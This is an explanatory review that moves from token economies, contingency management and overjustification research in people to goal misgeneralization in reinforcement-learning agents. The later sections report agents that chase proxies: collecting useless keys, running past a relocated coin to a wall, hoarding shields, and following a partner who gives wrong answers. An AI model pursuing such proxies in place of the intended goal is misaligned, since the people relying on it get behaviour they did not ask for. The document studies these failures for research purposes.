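Vague rules can weaken a token program. Staff at one psychiatric facility for children had been giving tokens for following instructions such as "be nice". They replaced that instruction with one to stay at least two feet away from other children, and the children earned more tokens. Shortening the wait before tokens could be exchanged helped even more.

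*Empirically Based Psychosocial Therapies for Schizophrenia* describes a national schizophrenia guideline that recommends token programs in long-term hospital and residential care, provided that patients have basic amenities and other treatment. The best-known supporting trial, published by Gordon Paul and Robert Lentz in 1977, compared a program of tokens and structured teaching with a therapeutic community and with ordinary hospital care. More than 90% of patients in the token program eventually achieved lasting release, compared with about 70% in the therapeutic community and fewer than half in ordinary care. The design can't separate the effect of the tokens from that of the teaching. A 2000 Cochrane review by McMonagle and Sultana found only three randomized trials, all small, with 110 participants in total.

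Token programs very probably change behavior while they run, since the rewarded behavior often becomes less frequent when a program stops and more frequent again when it resumes. The average size of this effect, and how much of it comes from the tokens themselves, are much less certain.

### Tokens that buy something and tokens that don't

Researchers often measure how much someone wants a token with a progressive-ratio schedule, in which each reward takes more work than the last. The point at which the person stops working is called the breakpoint. In 2015 Fiske and colleagues used such a schedule with two autistic students. According to Hangen's (2020) summary in *An Assessment of Token Value and Effectiveness*, the students worked steadily for primary reinforcers, variably for tokens they could exchange, and little for tokens that had never been paired with anything.

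One of the two students worked more for exchangeable tokens than for the primary reinforcer. The amounts of reward in the two conditions weren't equal, so this doesn't necessarily show that the tokens had extra value. In a 2023 replication in the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*, Hangen and colleagues made the amounts equal, trained all participants on the tokens in the same way, and included participants without disabilities. They conclude in their abstract, reprinted in Behaviorist Book Club's *An assessment of token value and effectiveness*, that paired tokens may work as reinforcers but less consistently than primary ones.

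The children responded little for unpaired tokens, which rules out the possibility that they simply liked collecting small objects. Finding out what happens when tokens lose their value would take a devaluation test, because the unpaired tokens never had any.

In 2008, Moher and colleagues let children have their fill of a backup reinforcer, an item that tokens could be exchanged for. Satiation affected the children's work for tokens less when the tokens had several backups than when they had one. We would expect this if the tokens were worth only what they bought, and it supports Skinner's view of generalized reinforcers better than the pigeon experiments did.

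Many comparisons of tokens with food can't isolate the effect of the tokens because, as *Comparing the Reinforcing Efficacy of Tokens and Primary Reinforcers* points out, the child in the token condition usually gets the food as well in the end. A better comparison is with a tandem schedule, which requires the same work for the same reward but gives no tokens along the way. If tokens are rewarding in themselves, people should work harder for tokens and the reward than they do under the tandem schedule.

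*A comparison of token and tandem schedules of reinforcement on response patterns* reports results for four adolescents with autism or related disorders. Two worked at the same rate with and without tokens. Tokens slowed the third only when the work requirement was high, and slowed the fourth at requirements common in clinics.

*Differential effects of token production and exchange on responding of children* reports a more mixed result in three autistic children. Compared with matched schedules of reinforcement, the children worked faster and paused for less time when earning tokens if the requirement was low, but worked more slowly and paused longer if it was high. Fantino's delay-reduction theory can explain this reversal more easily than a fixed bonus for each token can, because when the requirement is high, the first token signals that the reward is still a long way off.

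Each experiment included too few children to provide strong evidence against a small independent value, but researchers who controlled for the backup reinforcer have found no consistent sign of one.

### When the tokens stop

In all six of Ayllon and Azrin's experiments, the reinforced behavior dropped considerably when reinforcement ended. Contingency management programs for drug use provide larger, better-controlled tests of what happens after reinforcement ends. In these programs, people receive vouchers, gift cards or a chance to win a prize for meeting a target, usually a drug-free urine sample.

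Contingency management programs work well while the rewards last. *Treatment of stimulant use disorder* reports consistently positive results for people who use stimulants. In *Contingency Management for Patients Receiving Medication for Opioid Use Disorder*, a meta-analysis, the average effect on abstinence was 0.58 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.69), or an odds ratio of about 2.9 by a standard conversion.

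The benefit is much smaller after treatment ends. Ginley, Pfund and colleagues (2021) combined 23 trials that tested for drugs up to a year later and found an odds ratio of 1.22 in favor of contingency management. If 40% of the comparison group were abstinent, about 45% of the contingency management group would be. The two analyses covered different patients, so the fall from 2.9 to 1.22 only roughly indicates how much of the effect disappears.

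Anthony DeFulio and Kenneth Silverman (2011) gave people with a history of cocaine use a year of paid work. One group could keep working at full pay only if they stayed off cocaine, while the other could work regardless. During that year, about 83% of the first group's samples were free of cocaine, compared with 54% of the second group's. In the year after the work ended, the figures were 44% and 50%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

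*Use of a sequential multiple assignment randomized trial to test contingency management* notes that shorter programs tend to show larger effects, which may mean that incentives become less effective over time even while they continue. But shorter programs may differ in whom they treat or how much they pay.

Patients may relapse when a clinic stops giving them vouchers for abstinence. We would expect this whether they wanted the vouchers for what they could buy or had come to like them for their own sake, because either way abstinence no longer earns them vouchers. To tell these motives apart, a clinic would have to keep giving out vouchers after shops stopped accepting them, which would be hard to justify in treatment.

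### Weaning people off tokens

Practitioners usually plan to end a program by gradually reducing the rewards. The simplest method, thinning, requires more work for each token. *A Retrospective Consecutive Controlled Case Series Analysis of the Assessment and Treatment* describes a patient on an inpatient unit for autistic children who at first earned a token for every task. After the patient worked consistently without running off, the requirement rose to five tasks per token, and sessions lengthened from 10 to 15 minutes. After ten more sessions with little challenging behavior, the requirement rose to 15 tasks, and the reward period grew to five minutes. Thinning made the program easier to run, but the patient was still earning tokens at the end.

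Thinning also increases the work needed to buy anything in the store. If a snack costs two tokens and each token takes five tasks, the snack takes ten tasks, and doubling the work per token makes it twenty. People may then stop working altogether. Hackenberg therefore recommends keeping the work per token constant and requiring people to collect more tokens before each exchange, so that they wait longer but do the same amount of work for each item.

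Waiting to exchange tokens also has drawbacks. In a residential program for young people who hadn't responded to tokens, staff doubled the exchange opportunities from one a day to two and halved the points needed to earn a privilege. The residents earned more rewards and had fewer severe outbursts. A long wait for the exchange usually does less harm than a delay in giving the token. Leon and colleagues (2016) found that delays of only three to six seconds before the token reduced responding. Cesarano suggests that the token itself produces a prediction error, so learning depends mainly on how soon the token follows the action.

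Exchanging tokens on unpredictable days may help people tolerate the wait. In a fifth- and sixth-grade class, McLaughlin and Malaby (1976) compared exchanges every five days with exchanges at varying intervals that averaged five days. Students completed between 88% and 100% of their assignments on the fixed schedule and 100% on the varied one. The study covered only one class, and its students were already completing nearly all their work.

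The satiation results suggest that varying the backup rewards prevents boredom, but variety doesn't prepare people for life without tokens. For that, the behavior has to start bringing other rewards, such as a teacher's praise, success at the task or satisfaction with a record of progress. A search of 697 articles on maintaining gains after token programs found 37 suitable studies. Combined methods did best, usually thinning or fading the tokens together with praise or self-management. About 70% of the combined programs included social rewards or self-monitoring, but very few studies compared methods directly.

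Based on the learning rules, thinning alone may only delay the decline, because someone used to working a long time between tokens takes longer to notice that the tokens have stopped. The behavior can therefore persist without gaining any new source of value. Praise and success can sustain the behavior indefinitely if they continue after the program ends.

### When rewards make an activity less attractive

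Critics of token economies often object that paying people for an activity makes them enjoy it less. Psychologists call this the undermining effect, or overjustification. The activity loses value whether or not the token becomes more valuable.

In *Overjustification in a Token Economy* (1976), David Greene, Betty Sternberg and Mark Lepper first let elementary-school children choose freely among several mathematics activities. They then gave most of the children tokens only for certain activities, while a control group could earn tokens for any of them. The children spent more time on the activities that earned tokens. After the tokens stopped, children who had been rewarded only for certain activities tended to spend less time on them than the control group did, though the effect varied between groups.

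Ordinary value learning doesn't predict undermining. Suppose a child's enjoyment of a game is worth 0.4 and the token adds 0.5, so the learned value of playing is 0.9. When the tokens stop, a learning rate of 0.5 brings the estimate down to 0.65, then 0.525, then 0.4625. It approaches 0.4 but never falls below it, so the child should end up liking the game as much as before. For undermining to occur, something else must change.

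Lepper proposes that children who see themselves playing for tokens conclude that they don't much like the game. Edward Deci and Richard Ryan argue instead that rewards feel controlling, which reduces people's sense that they chose the activity. Behaviorists have suggested that the children are tired of an activity they have just done so much, or that it seems dull right after a period of rewards. If either is true, interest should return with time.

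The largest early dispute was over how common the effect is. Judy Cameron and David Pierce (1994) combined 96 experiments and found that rewards did not reduce interest overall. They did find a small drop in time spent on the activity when people had expected a tangible reward just for doing it. Deci, Richard Koestner and Ryan (1999) objected that this analysis had combined dull tasks with interesting ones, although a dull task has little interest to lose. Their own meta-analysis of 128 experiments gave these effects on how much time people chose to spend on an interesting activity afterward:

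| Type of reward | Effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Tangible, for taking part | −0.40 |
| Tangible, for finishing | −0.36 |
| Tangible, for doing well | −0.28 |
| Praise or positive feedback | +0.33 |

Unexpected rewards had no significant effect, presumably because people could not have been working for them.

Cameron, Katherine Banko and Pierce replied in 2001 with an analysis of 145 studies, this time separating dull tasks from interesting ones. Rewards increased the time people later spent on dull tasks. Expected tangible rewards reduced the time people later spent on interesting tasks when the rewards were only loosely tied to performance, but not when people earned them by meeting a clear standard.

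Both sides therefore accept that rewarding people just for doing something they already enjoy can reduce their interest in it. They still disagree about rewards for doing well, and their conclusions depend partly on how they classified the experiments. Many experiments also measured interest only briefly after a short period of reward, so they are a poor guide to the effects of months in a token economy. Patients on Ayllon and Azrin's ward hardly worked when their tokens were free, so they probably had little interest in the jobs that rewards could reduce.

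### Points and uneaten chocolate

People can also pursue points in a way that leaves them worse off. In *Medium Maximization* (2003), Christopher Hsee, Fang Yu and colleagues offered some participants a choice between a six-minute task that earned vanilla ice cream and a seven-minute task that earned pistachio. Others chose between the same tasks for points, with 60 for the short task and 100 for the long one. They could get vanilla with 50 to 99 points and pistachio with 100 or more. Each task still led to the same ice cream, but more people chose the long task when it earned points, even though most preferred vanilla.

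Hsee and colleagues concluded that people had pursued the medium and overlooked what it bought. More points usually buy something better, so these participants may have applied a useful habit where it didn't fit. That would be misattached value, because they would have treated the number of points as a measure of the ice cream's quality. Some may also have assumed pistachio was the better product because it required more points. Under either explanation, they need not have wanted the points for their own sake. A single choice also can't show whether they would have corrected the mistake with practice.

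Hsee, Jiao Zhang and colleagues (2013) ran something close to a surplus test in *Overearning*. For five minutes, participants could relax to pleasant music or interrupt it with an unpleasant noise to earn chocolates. They then had five minutes to eat the chocolates and had to leave behind any they didn't eat. Some participants earned a chocolate for every 20 noises and others for every 120. Those who needed only 20 earned nearly 11 chocolates on average and ate a little over 4.

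People could eat the chocolates, so they weren't tokens, but any left uneaten were worthless. The rules also removed the usual reason to save. Participants may have earned a few extra in case they got hungry, but that hardly explains more than six extra.

People on the two rates did about the same amount of work. Hsee and colleagues call this mindless accumulation, meaning that people worked until they felt tired instead of stopping when they had enough. When the experimenters prompted people to think about what they would do with their earnings, or limited how much they could earn, people accumulated less and were happier. The effect of the prompt is evidence against the idea that people wanted a large pile of chocolate for its own sake, since thinking about how they would use it shouldn't have changed that desire. They seem to have known when to stop but not used that knowledge, like a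 planner that doesn't look far enough ahead.

### Money as a tool and as a drug

Money is the most familiar token, and many people seem to want more of it than they could use. Stephen Lea and Paul Webley (2006), in *Money as Tool, Money as Drug*, compared two explanations. In the tool theory, people want money only because they can exchange it for other things. In the drug theory, money also acts, as nicotine does, on a motive that evolved for something else. They use "drug" as an analogy and don't claim that money is chemically addictive. They suggest that money may draw on human tendencies to trade favors and to play with objects.

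They argue that the tool theory can't explain everything people do with money. People grow attached to particular coins and notes and resist replacing them, even when the new ones buy the same things. They often find cash unacceptable as a gift when an object of the same price would be welcome. They respond to the number on a price or paycheck as well as to what the money will buy, which economists call money illusion.

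Eldar Shafir, Peter Diamond and Amos Tversky (1997) demonstrated money illusion with a story about two women on the same starting salary. Ann gets a 2% raise when there is no inflation, and Barbara gets a 5% raise when inflation is 4%. Most people correctly said that Ann was better off economically, but most of those asked who was happier chose Barbara.

These observations don't all support the drug theory. Money illusion could reflect a learned value that is out of date or attached to the wrong thing, because a bigger paycheck usually buys more and inflation is easy to overlook. Someone who gives cash as a gift may seem to have made no effort, which matters to the recipient even if money is only a tool. Several commentators on Lea and Webley's article argued that ordinary learning could explain much of their evidence. Someone who has spent money on thousands of different things may feel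 pleased to receive it without thinking of any of them, just as a rat will work for a cue that has come before food.

No behavior could contradict the tool theory if the things money buys include security, status and the pleasure of having money. The theory is testable only if we specify money's uses in advance and then remove them.

### Value capture and chosen goals

In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a different way for a measure to become an end. People whose values are rich and hard to put into words enter a setting that offers a simpler version of those values, often a number, and that version comes to dominate their reasoning about what to do. Someone who buys a fitness tracker to be healthier may end up caring about the step count, and a student who came to learn may end up caring about grades.

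In value capture, a researcher accepts citations as the measure of good work and keeps chasing them even after getting tenure. A researcher who is only responding to an incentive, such as keeping a job, still knows what the citations are for and can stop chasing them once tenured. Nguyen worries that captured people let an institution decide what matters to them, using a number that was designed to compare thousands of people and is unlikely to fit any one life. Nguyen uses philosophical argument and examples to show what value capture would be like, but does not establish how often it happens.

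Conditioning may contribute to value capture, but it isn't necessary. People can decide to treat something as a success, or accept another person's word for it, before it has ever led to a reward. Molinaro and Collins (2025), in *Reward Function Compression Facilitates Goal-Dependent Reinforcement Learning*, studied this in an experiment where participants learned by trial and error which of three keys went with each of six pictures. In some blocks, a correct answer produced "+1". In others, it produced an abstract image that the experimenters had labeled as the goal just before the trial, and a mistake produced a different image.

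People learned from the goal images, though not as well as from points. In the first experiment, with 54 participants, they learned better from points even when a block had only one goal image, and learning got worse as the number of goal images rose from one to four. Each trial had only one goal to remember, and participants recognized it about equally well in every condition. Molinaro and Collins think holding the goals in working memory, the mind's limited short-term store, left less capacity for learning the keys.

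Having more images also meant seeing each one less often, so the second experiment, with 51 participants, kept the number and frequency of images the same. In some blocks a simple rule identified the goals, for example that every filled shape was a goal. In others participants had to consider shape, color and fill together. They learned the keys better when a simple rule applied ($p = 0.002$). They also responded faster to goal images over time, from 422 milliseconds in early goal blocks to 316 in later ones. Molinaro and Collins propose that people compressed the goals into a short rule and stored it in long-term memory, so that applying it took little effort.

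If they are right, people can write part of their own reward function by following an instruction, which isn't possible for an agent whose reward comes only from its training process. The experiments also suggest that simple numbers are attractive as goals because a number is about the shortest possible rule for success. That supports part of Nguyen's account, although none of the participants started with a richer value that the number could replace.

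A simpler explanation is that the goal image guided learning by showing participants that they had pressed the right key. They presumably wanted to do the task well, so the image could have helped them learn without being rewarding in itself. To test whether it had become rewarding in itself, the experimenters would have to offer it later, when it no longer indicated a correct answer, and see whether anyone would work for it.

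### Saving for an uncertain future

Someone who keeps earning tokens without spending them may value the tokens themselves, or may be preparing for a time when they will be useful. Suppose a person has enough tokens for everything she wants today, but there is a 10% chance that she'll need one more tomorrow, when it would be worth 5 to her. An extra token is then worth $0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$, so she should earn it if avoiding the effort is worth less than that to her. If all tokens expire tonight, the extra token is worth nothing.

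The two motives therefore predict different behavior. Saving for the future should increase when the future becomes less certain and stop when people know that their tokens will soon be useless. Wanting tokens as ends should continue in both cases, at least at first. Some token economies already limit saving with expiration dates, which practitioners could use to run a surplus test. Hackenberg warns that people with saved tokens often become less willing to earn more, as Moos did, which suggests that their desire for tokens has a limit.

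Money is harder to test because it rarely expires. Many retired people spend their savings much more slowly than they would if they planned to use them up in an average lifetime. This isn't necessarily attachment to money, because they don't know how long they will live or what care they will need. Mariacristina De Nardi, Eric French and John Jones (2010) modeled the savings of single retired Americans and found that the risk of a long life with high medical bills explained much of this caution, especially among those with higher incomes. Some people also want to leave money to their children, and wealth can bring influence without being spent. None of these reasons for saving applied in Hsee's laboratory, where participants knew that their chocolates would be worthless in five minutes.

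## Whether value functions attach to the means instead of the reward

In Hsee's laboratory, people kept earning chocolates that they would have to leave behind. Some reinforcement learning agents have similarly kept collecting keys they could not use. This does not show that the agents valued keys more than what the keys open, because an agent's behavior does not always match its value function. The researchers who trained these agents examined the value function only in a different game.

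### Keys and chests

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) built a maze game with keys and chests by adapting one from Procgen. Procgen is a set of arcade-style games in which a program generates new levels, so agents can't rely on memorized routes. When the agent touches a key, the key moves to an inventory in the top right corner of the screen. When the agent touches a chest while holding a key, the chest opens and the key disappears. Each opened chest earns a reward and keys earn nothing, so the keys are tokens that the agent exchanges for reward.

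Langosco and colleagues trained agents in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested them without further training in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys could never open anything. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in the inventory display, which it already held, and left chests unopened. Langosco and colleagues describe the key collecting as routine but give no rate.

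In training, this behavior was close to the best available. An agent in a maze with $k$ keys and $c$ chests can open at most $\min(k, c)$ chests. With 4 keys and 8 chests, each key lets it open one more chest. With 8 keys and 4 chests, any key after the fourth is useless. An agent that treats every key as worth a chest is right throughout training, but it overvalues half the keys in the test. Discounting also gave the agent little reason to skip keys, because at a discount factor of 0.999 per step, a 50-step detour reduces the value of later rewards by only about 5%.

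Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agents may also have learned to collect keys because keys are a less sparse target than opened chests. Picking up a key brings no reward, so the critic must first begin to value keys. Frequent pickups could then speed up learning, because each one can produce a prediction error that strengthens the moves leading to it.

The experiment is a surplus test rather than a devaluation test, because a chest was worth as much in the test as in training. In the devaluation experiments, rats worked for a cue after the food paired with it had made them sick. The agents also can't have valued keys in their own right, since the programmers set the reward for a key to zero. The obvious remaining explanation is misattached value. In training, a critic could have predicted the return well by counting keys and ignoring chests.

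Langosco and colleagues didn't examine the critic in this game, however. They used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), in which the critic only helps to train the actor, so it has no direct influence on what the agent does in the test. The test therefore shows what the actor learned, which may be only to head for any key in view.

Psychologists disagree about a similar question in people. *Theory-based Habit Modeling for Enhancing Behavior Prediction* (2021) contrasts accounts in which habits come from model-free reinforcement learning with accounts in which they are only situation-action associations strengthened by repetition. According to *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026), more recent accounts favor repetition. But practice doesn't reliably produce habits in the laboratory. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*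 (2026) describes five failed attempts by de Wit and colleagues to create habits in healthy people by training them far beyond what the task required.

The agents tried to reach the keys shown in the inventory display, although they already had those keys. An agent that pursued keys only for their use would have no reason to do this, so the appearance of a key was apparently enough to attract these agents. The critic may have assigned keys a high value and so trained the actor to pursue them, or moving toward keys may have led to reward nearly every time.

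A new action would distinguish a learned value for keys from a habit of collecting them. Suppose the experimenters remove the chests, add a switch that produces a key, and turn learning back on. The agent has no habit of using the switch, and using it never earns a reward. If the agent learns to use it anyway, the critic's value for keys must be reinforcing the action. The effect should be brief, as in the tests with animals.

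### What the critic valued in CoinRun

Langosco and colleagues examined the critic in CoinRun, a Procgen game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and ends the episode. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

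The researchers then gave the critic 950 images from different stages of the levels, some with a coin in view and some without. Its value estimates were much higher at the end of the level than anywhere else, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

A good critic should give little weight to a coin in the middle of a level. Its estimates are for the current policy, which usually runs past such a coin, so the coin adds little to the reward the agent will actually get. But the critic also gave a high value to images of the end of the level with no coin, and this counts against it because an agent that stays at the wall there will earn nothing.

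Langosco and colleagues also mapped which parts of the image most affected the estimate. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. They caution that the coin may still matter somewhat and that it is often hard to tell from such maps whether a feature raises or lowers the estimate.

The actor may have responded somewhat to the coin. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would miss a coin it couldn't see, and their agent missed the real coin less often. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and made the coin invisible in some tests. Their agent earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, so it apparently collected coins only by chance.

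The cause is the same as with the white poker chips. The coin and the wall always appeared together in training, so the critic could make accurate predictions from either one. Moving the coin in as few as 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that some ways of choosing training levels also make agents more robust to this failure.

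CoinRun is good evidence that a value function can attach to something that merely accompanies the reward. But the wall in CoinRun is not a means to the coin, in the way that a key is a means to opening a chest in Keys and Chests, and the Keys and Chests experiment did not include measurements of the critic's value estimates. A fairly simple experiment could fill this gap by giving that critic pairs of images that differ only by one surplus key and checking whether its estimate rises with the extra key.

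### Why the actor and critic disagreed

Langosco and colleagues next changed the wall at the end of the CoinRun level so that the agent could walk through it. The critic's value estimate was highest just before the agent passed through the wall, so an actor aiming for whatever the critic valued most should have stopped at the wall or come back to it. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept heading right through it every time.

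The critic had learned to assign value to being at the wall, and the actor had learned to move right. These led to the same behavior in training because the agent couldn't move right past the solid wall. Langosco and colleagues call the actor's goal "a non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy" and attribute the disagreement to different inductive biases, meaning that the actor and the critic tend to learn different patterns from the same experience.

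Another, simpler reason to expect the critic and the actor to differ is that the critic learns to estimate the value of each situation, while the actor learns which move to make there. The agent never went beyond the wall during training, so a low value estimate for that area could not have discouraged it from moving right. The actor had learned only that moving right was correct everywhere the agent had been.

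How much the actor depends on the critic during training varies with a setting called $\lambda$. PPO scores each action by its advantage, or how much better things turned out than the critic expected. As Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, set out, the score is a weighted average:

$$A = (1-\lambda)\big(A_1 + \lambda A_2 + \dots + \lambda^{D-2} A_{D-1}\big) + \lambda^{D-1} A_D$$

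$D$ is the number of steps left in the episode. $A_k$ counts the real rewards over the next $k$ steps and uses the critic's estimate for the rest. Only the last term, $A_D$, reaches the actual outcome. Langosco and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.95, so for an action 100 steps before the end, the actual outcome has a weight of $0.95^{99}$, or about 0.6%, and the rest of the score relies on the critic's later estimates.

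The critic played a large part in training the actor, but the actor still ended up with a different goal, so correcting the critic's values after training would not correct the behavior. Langosco and colleagues point out that the actor could go wrong even if the critic had learned the true value function.

*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) helps explain why the actor and the critic need different information. In its example, an agent inspects parts on an assembly line and must accept the good ones and reject the defective ones. To choose correctly, the actor only needs information about whether the current part is defective. To predict the total reward, the critic needs the number of parts left. Whether the current part is defective hardly affects the critic's prediction, because a competent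 actor will handle it correctly either way.

Agents trained on Procgen games showed a similar division. When the actor and critic had separate networks, the critic's network held 35% more information about which level the agent was in than a shared network did, and the actor's held 20% less. In Langosco and colleagues' agents, the actor and critic shared most of their network and separated only near the output, so these figures don't apply to them directly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that even when the actor and critic share a network, they may work best with different features, and training can then favor one at the other's expense.

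Garcin and colleagues also found that the critic affects what the agent experiences. When they gave the critic an extra learning task, the agent tended to collect data with more information relevant to that task. A critic that assigns value to the means instead of the reward might similarly steer the agent away from situations that would expose the mistake, though they didn't test this.

### Shields and the length of training

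Shah and colleagues produced a case closer to Keys and Chests. Their agents moved around a 14-by-14 grid that began with five apples, five shields and five monsters. An agent gained 1 point for each apple and lost 1 point for colliding with a monster without a shield. If it was carrying a shield, it lost no points, and the collision destroyed both the monster and the shield. Shields gave no reward themselves and were useless once the monsters were gone.

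In one experiment, agents trained on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps were all tested on 200 steps. Those trained on 25-step episodes collected more shields and fewer apples than those trained on 200-step episodes. The agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like the 200-step ones, and once the monsters were gone they picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random.

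During the first 25 steps, monsters are nearly always present, so an agent that always prefers shields does about as well as one that prefers them only when it needs protection. In longer episodes, the agent also acts after it has destroyed the monsters, so it can learn that shields can become useless. The amount of training doesn't explain the difference, since every agent trained for at least three billion steps, by which time its performance had leveled off.

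The 25-step agents partly adjusted to the change. Shah and colleagues place them in the middle of a range from always preferring shields to preferring them only when monsters are around. This is hard to reconcile with a fixed rule such as "go to the nearest shield". It could mean that the agents had learned something about monsters, or only that they were responding to whatever was nearby.

The test also changed two things at once, because after step 25 these agents faced few monsters and were in a longer episode than any in training. Starting them in a fresh grid with no monsters would show which change mattered.

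Shah and colleagues didn't report the critic's estimates in this experiment, and their definition of goal misgeneralization doesn't require them. By their definition, an agent has a goal if its behavior amounts to doing some task well, whether or not it represents that task internally. This is sensible for predicting what a system will do, but we can't use it to determine whether the shield has acquired value or the agent has only learned to pick shields up.

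In another example, the outcome itself turned bad. An agent had learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the experimenters replaced the expert with a partner that always chose a wrong order, the agent kept following and lost more and more points. It could see its past rewards on every step, but it had apparently never learned in training to stop following because of them, and it was not trained further during the test.

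### Changing the reward after training

The tests described so far changed the surroundings but not the reward. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) also changed the reward. They trained agents to find an object of a particular color and shape in a maze, such as a red diamond, and then retrained most of them to find a different object. Afterward, they put each agent in mazes containing two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

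Preferences from the first stage persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross favored blue objects and diamonds more than an agent trained only on the red cross did. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger and it learned much less about the second goal's new feature. For example, agents trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for crosses.

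Brown and Young explain this with a model inspired partly by Rescorla's work on associative learning. Each feature has a value, an object's value is the sum of its features' values, and training raises the value of the current goal to a fixed level. In a simplified version, the level is 1 and all features are equally noticeable, so they share each increase equally:

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
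|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

When the second stage starts, the red cross already has a value of 0.5 because it is red. The remaining 0.5 is split equally between red and the cross shape, so the cross shape gains only 0.25, which is a partial form of blocking. The agent ends up valuing diamonds twice as much as crosses, although crosses were part of the most recent goal and diamonds weren't.

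The full model correctly predicted the preferred object in about 88% of the pairs where agents had a clear preference. A version based only on the last stage of training was correct for 77%. Brown and Young trained only one agent for each training history, so some of the differences between agents may be due to chance.

This is closer to devaluation than the surplus tests are, but the agents never had the chance to find that the old object no longer gave a reward. The maze contained only the new goal in the second stage, so nothing directly corrected the old object's value. An animal whose cached value for a cue survives devaluation is in a similar position. The persistence therefore doesn't show that the preference would resist correction. Because Brown and Young measured choices, the persistent preference could lie in the actor, the critic or both.

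Language-model agents allow a more complete test. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* describes two ways to devalue an outcome after training, which test different abilities. The experimenter can set the outcome's reward to zero in a separate phase without telling the agent, which then has to discover the change from experience. Alternatively, the experimenter can tell the agent in its instructions that the outcome is now worthless. The agent could then stop the learned action at once, even with learning switched off, if it connects that action with what it has read.

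### Three other faults of value functions

A value function can be badly wrong without having attached value to the wrong thing. One common error is overestimation, which arises when an algorithm takes the highest of several noisy estimates. Q-learning, for example, updates its estimate of an action's value using the highest estimate among the next actions. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability. At least one estimate will be too high three times out of four, so the higher estimate averages $0.75 \times 1 + 0.25 \times (-1) = 0.5$. With ten such actions, the highest estimate averages nearly 1.

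Hado van Hasselt's double Q-learning (2010) reduces this problem by using one set of estimates to pick the action and another to evaluate it. In the example, the average then returns to 0 if the two sets have independent errors. Noise alone can cause this overestimation, even in the environment where the agent trained. Overestimation probably doesn't explain the CoinRun result, because PPO's critic estimates the return under the current policy without taking a maximum over actions.

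Slow updating, which leaves an agent with stale values, is a different problem. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent that never stopped learning earned a point for each tree it cut down, and trees grew back faster when more were standing. At first the agent was so clumsy that cutting faster always earned more points. As it improved, it cleared nearly every tree and then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. In runs where trees could not grow back once all were gone, the agent never recovered, because it had no trees left to learn from.

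A critic predicts the results of the current policy, so it can also fall behind when that policy changes. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, normally update the critic twice for each policy update. When they updated it only once, the trained language model did worse, and they concluded that the critic had not kept up. Faster updating can fix this kind of lag, but it wouldn't have helped in CoinRun's training levels, where the critic had nothing to correct.

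In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues reported in *Nature* that networks trained on a long series of tasks gradually become worse at learning new ones, which researchers call loss of plasticity. An outdated value might then persist because the network can no longer change it, however much contrary evidence it gets. Researchers can check for this by training a freshly initialized network on the same new experience. If the fresh network learns and the old one doesn't, the old one has lost plasticity.

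Brown and Young say their results are consistent with loss of plasticity, but their own model can account for them without it. In the table, the cross gains little value because red has already closed half the gap, and the learning rule stays the same throughout. Their agents also often recovered quickly after the goal changed, so most had evidently kept the ability to learn.

### Critics in language-model training

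Early RLHF systems mostly used PPO, so they had a critic. According to Wei and colleagues, open-source developers largely abandoned critics after DeepSeek got strong reasoning results with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The developers wanted to save memory and keep their systems simple, and they found learned value estimates unreliable.

If answer $i$ in a group of answers to the same prompt receives reward $R_i$, GRPO gives it an advantage of

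$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{s}$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the average reward in the group and $s$ is the standard deviation. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that this one score replaces the critic's separate score for each piece of text and applies equally to the whole answer. In a task with several stages, *Li²SAO* (2026) adds, every reasoning step and every use of a tool gets the same score.

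A policy trained without a critic can still attach to the wrong thing, even though it has no separate value function. Suppose two of four answers are correct, and only those two begin by restating the question. Each correct answer gets an advantage of about 0.87, and so does the restatement, even if it contributed nothing. If all four answers had restated the question, the restatement's positive and negative advantages would have canceled out. Over many prompts, accidental associations should cancel out too, but a habit that regularly accompanies correct answers will keep getting stronger.

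A language model can overuse a means without any reinforcement learning on the task. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a large language model from DeepMind, ten worked examples in which it had to ask for the values of two unknowns before solving an expression. When they gave it expressions with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, it often asked a question anyway, for example what 6 was. The examples contained no reward, and nobody had trained a critic for the task. Unnecessary key collecting is therefore weak evidence of a misattached value function, since similar behavior can arise without one.

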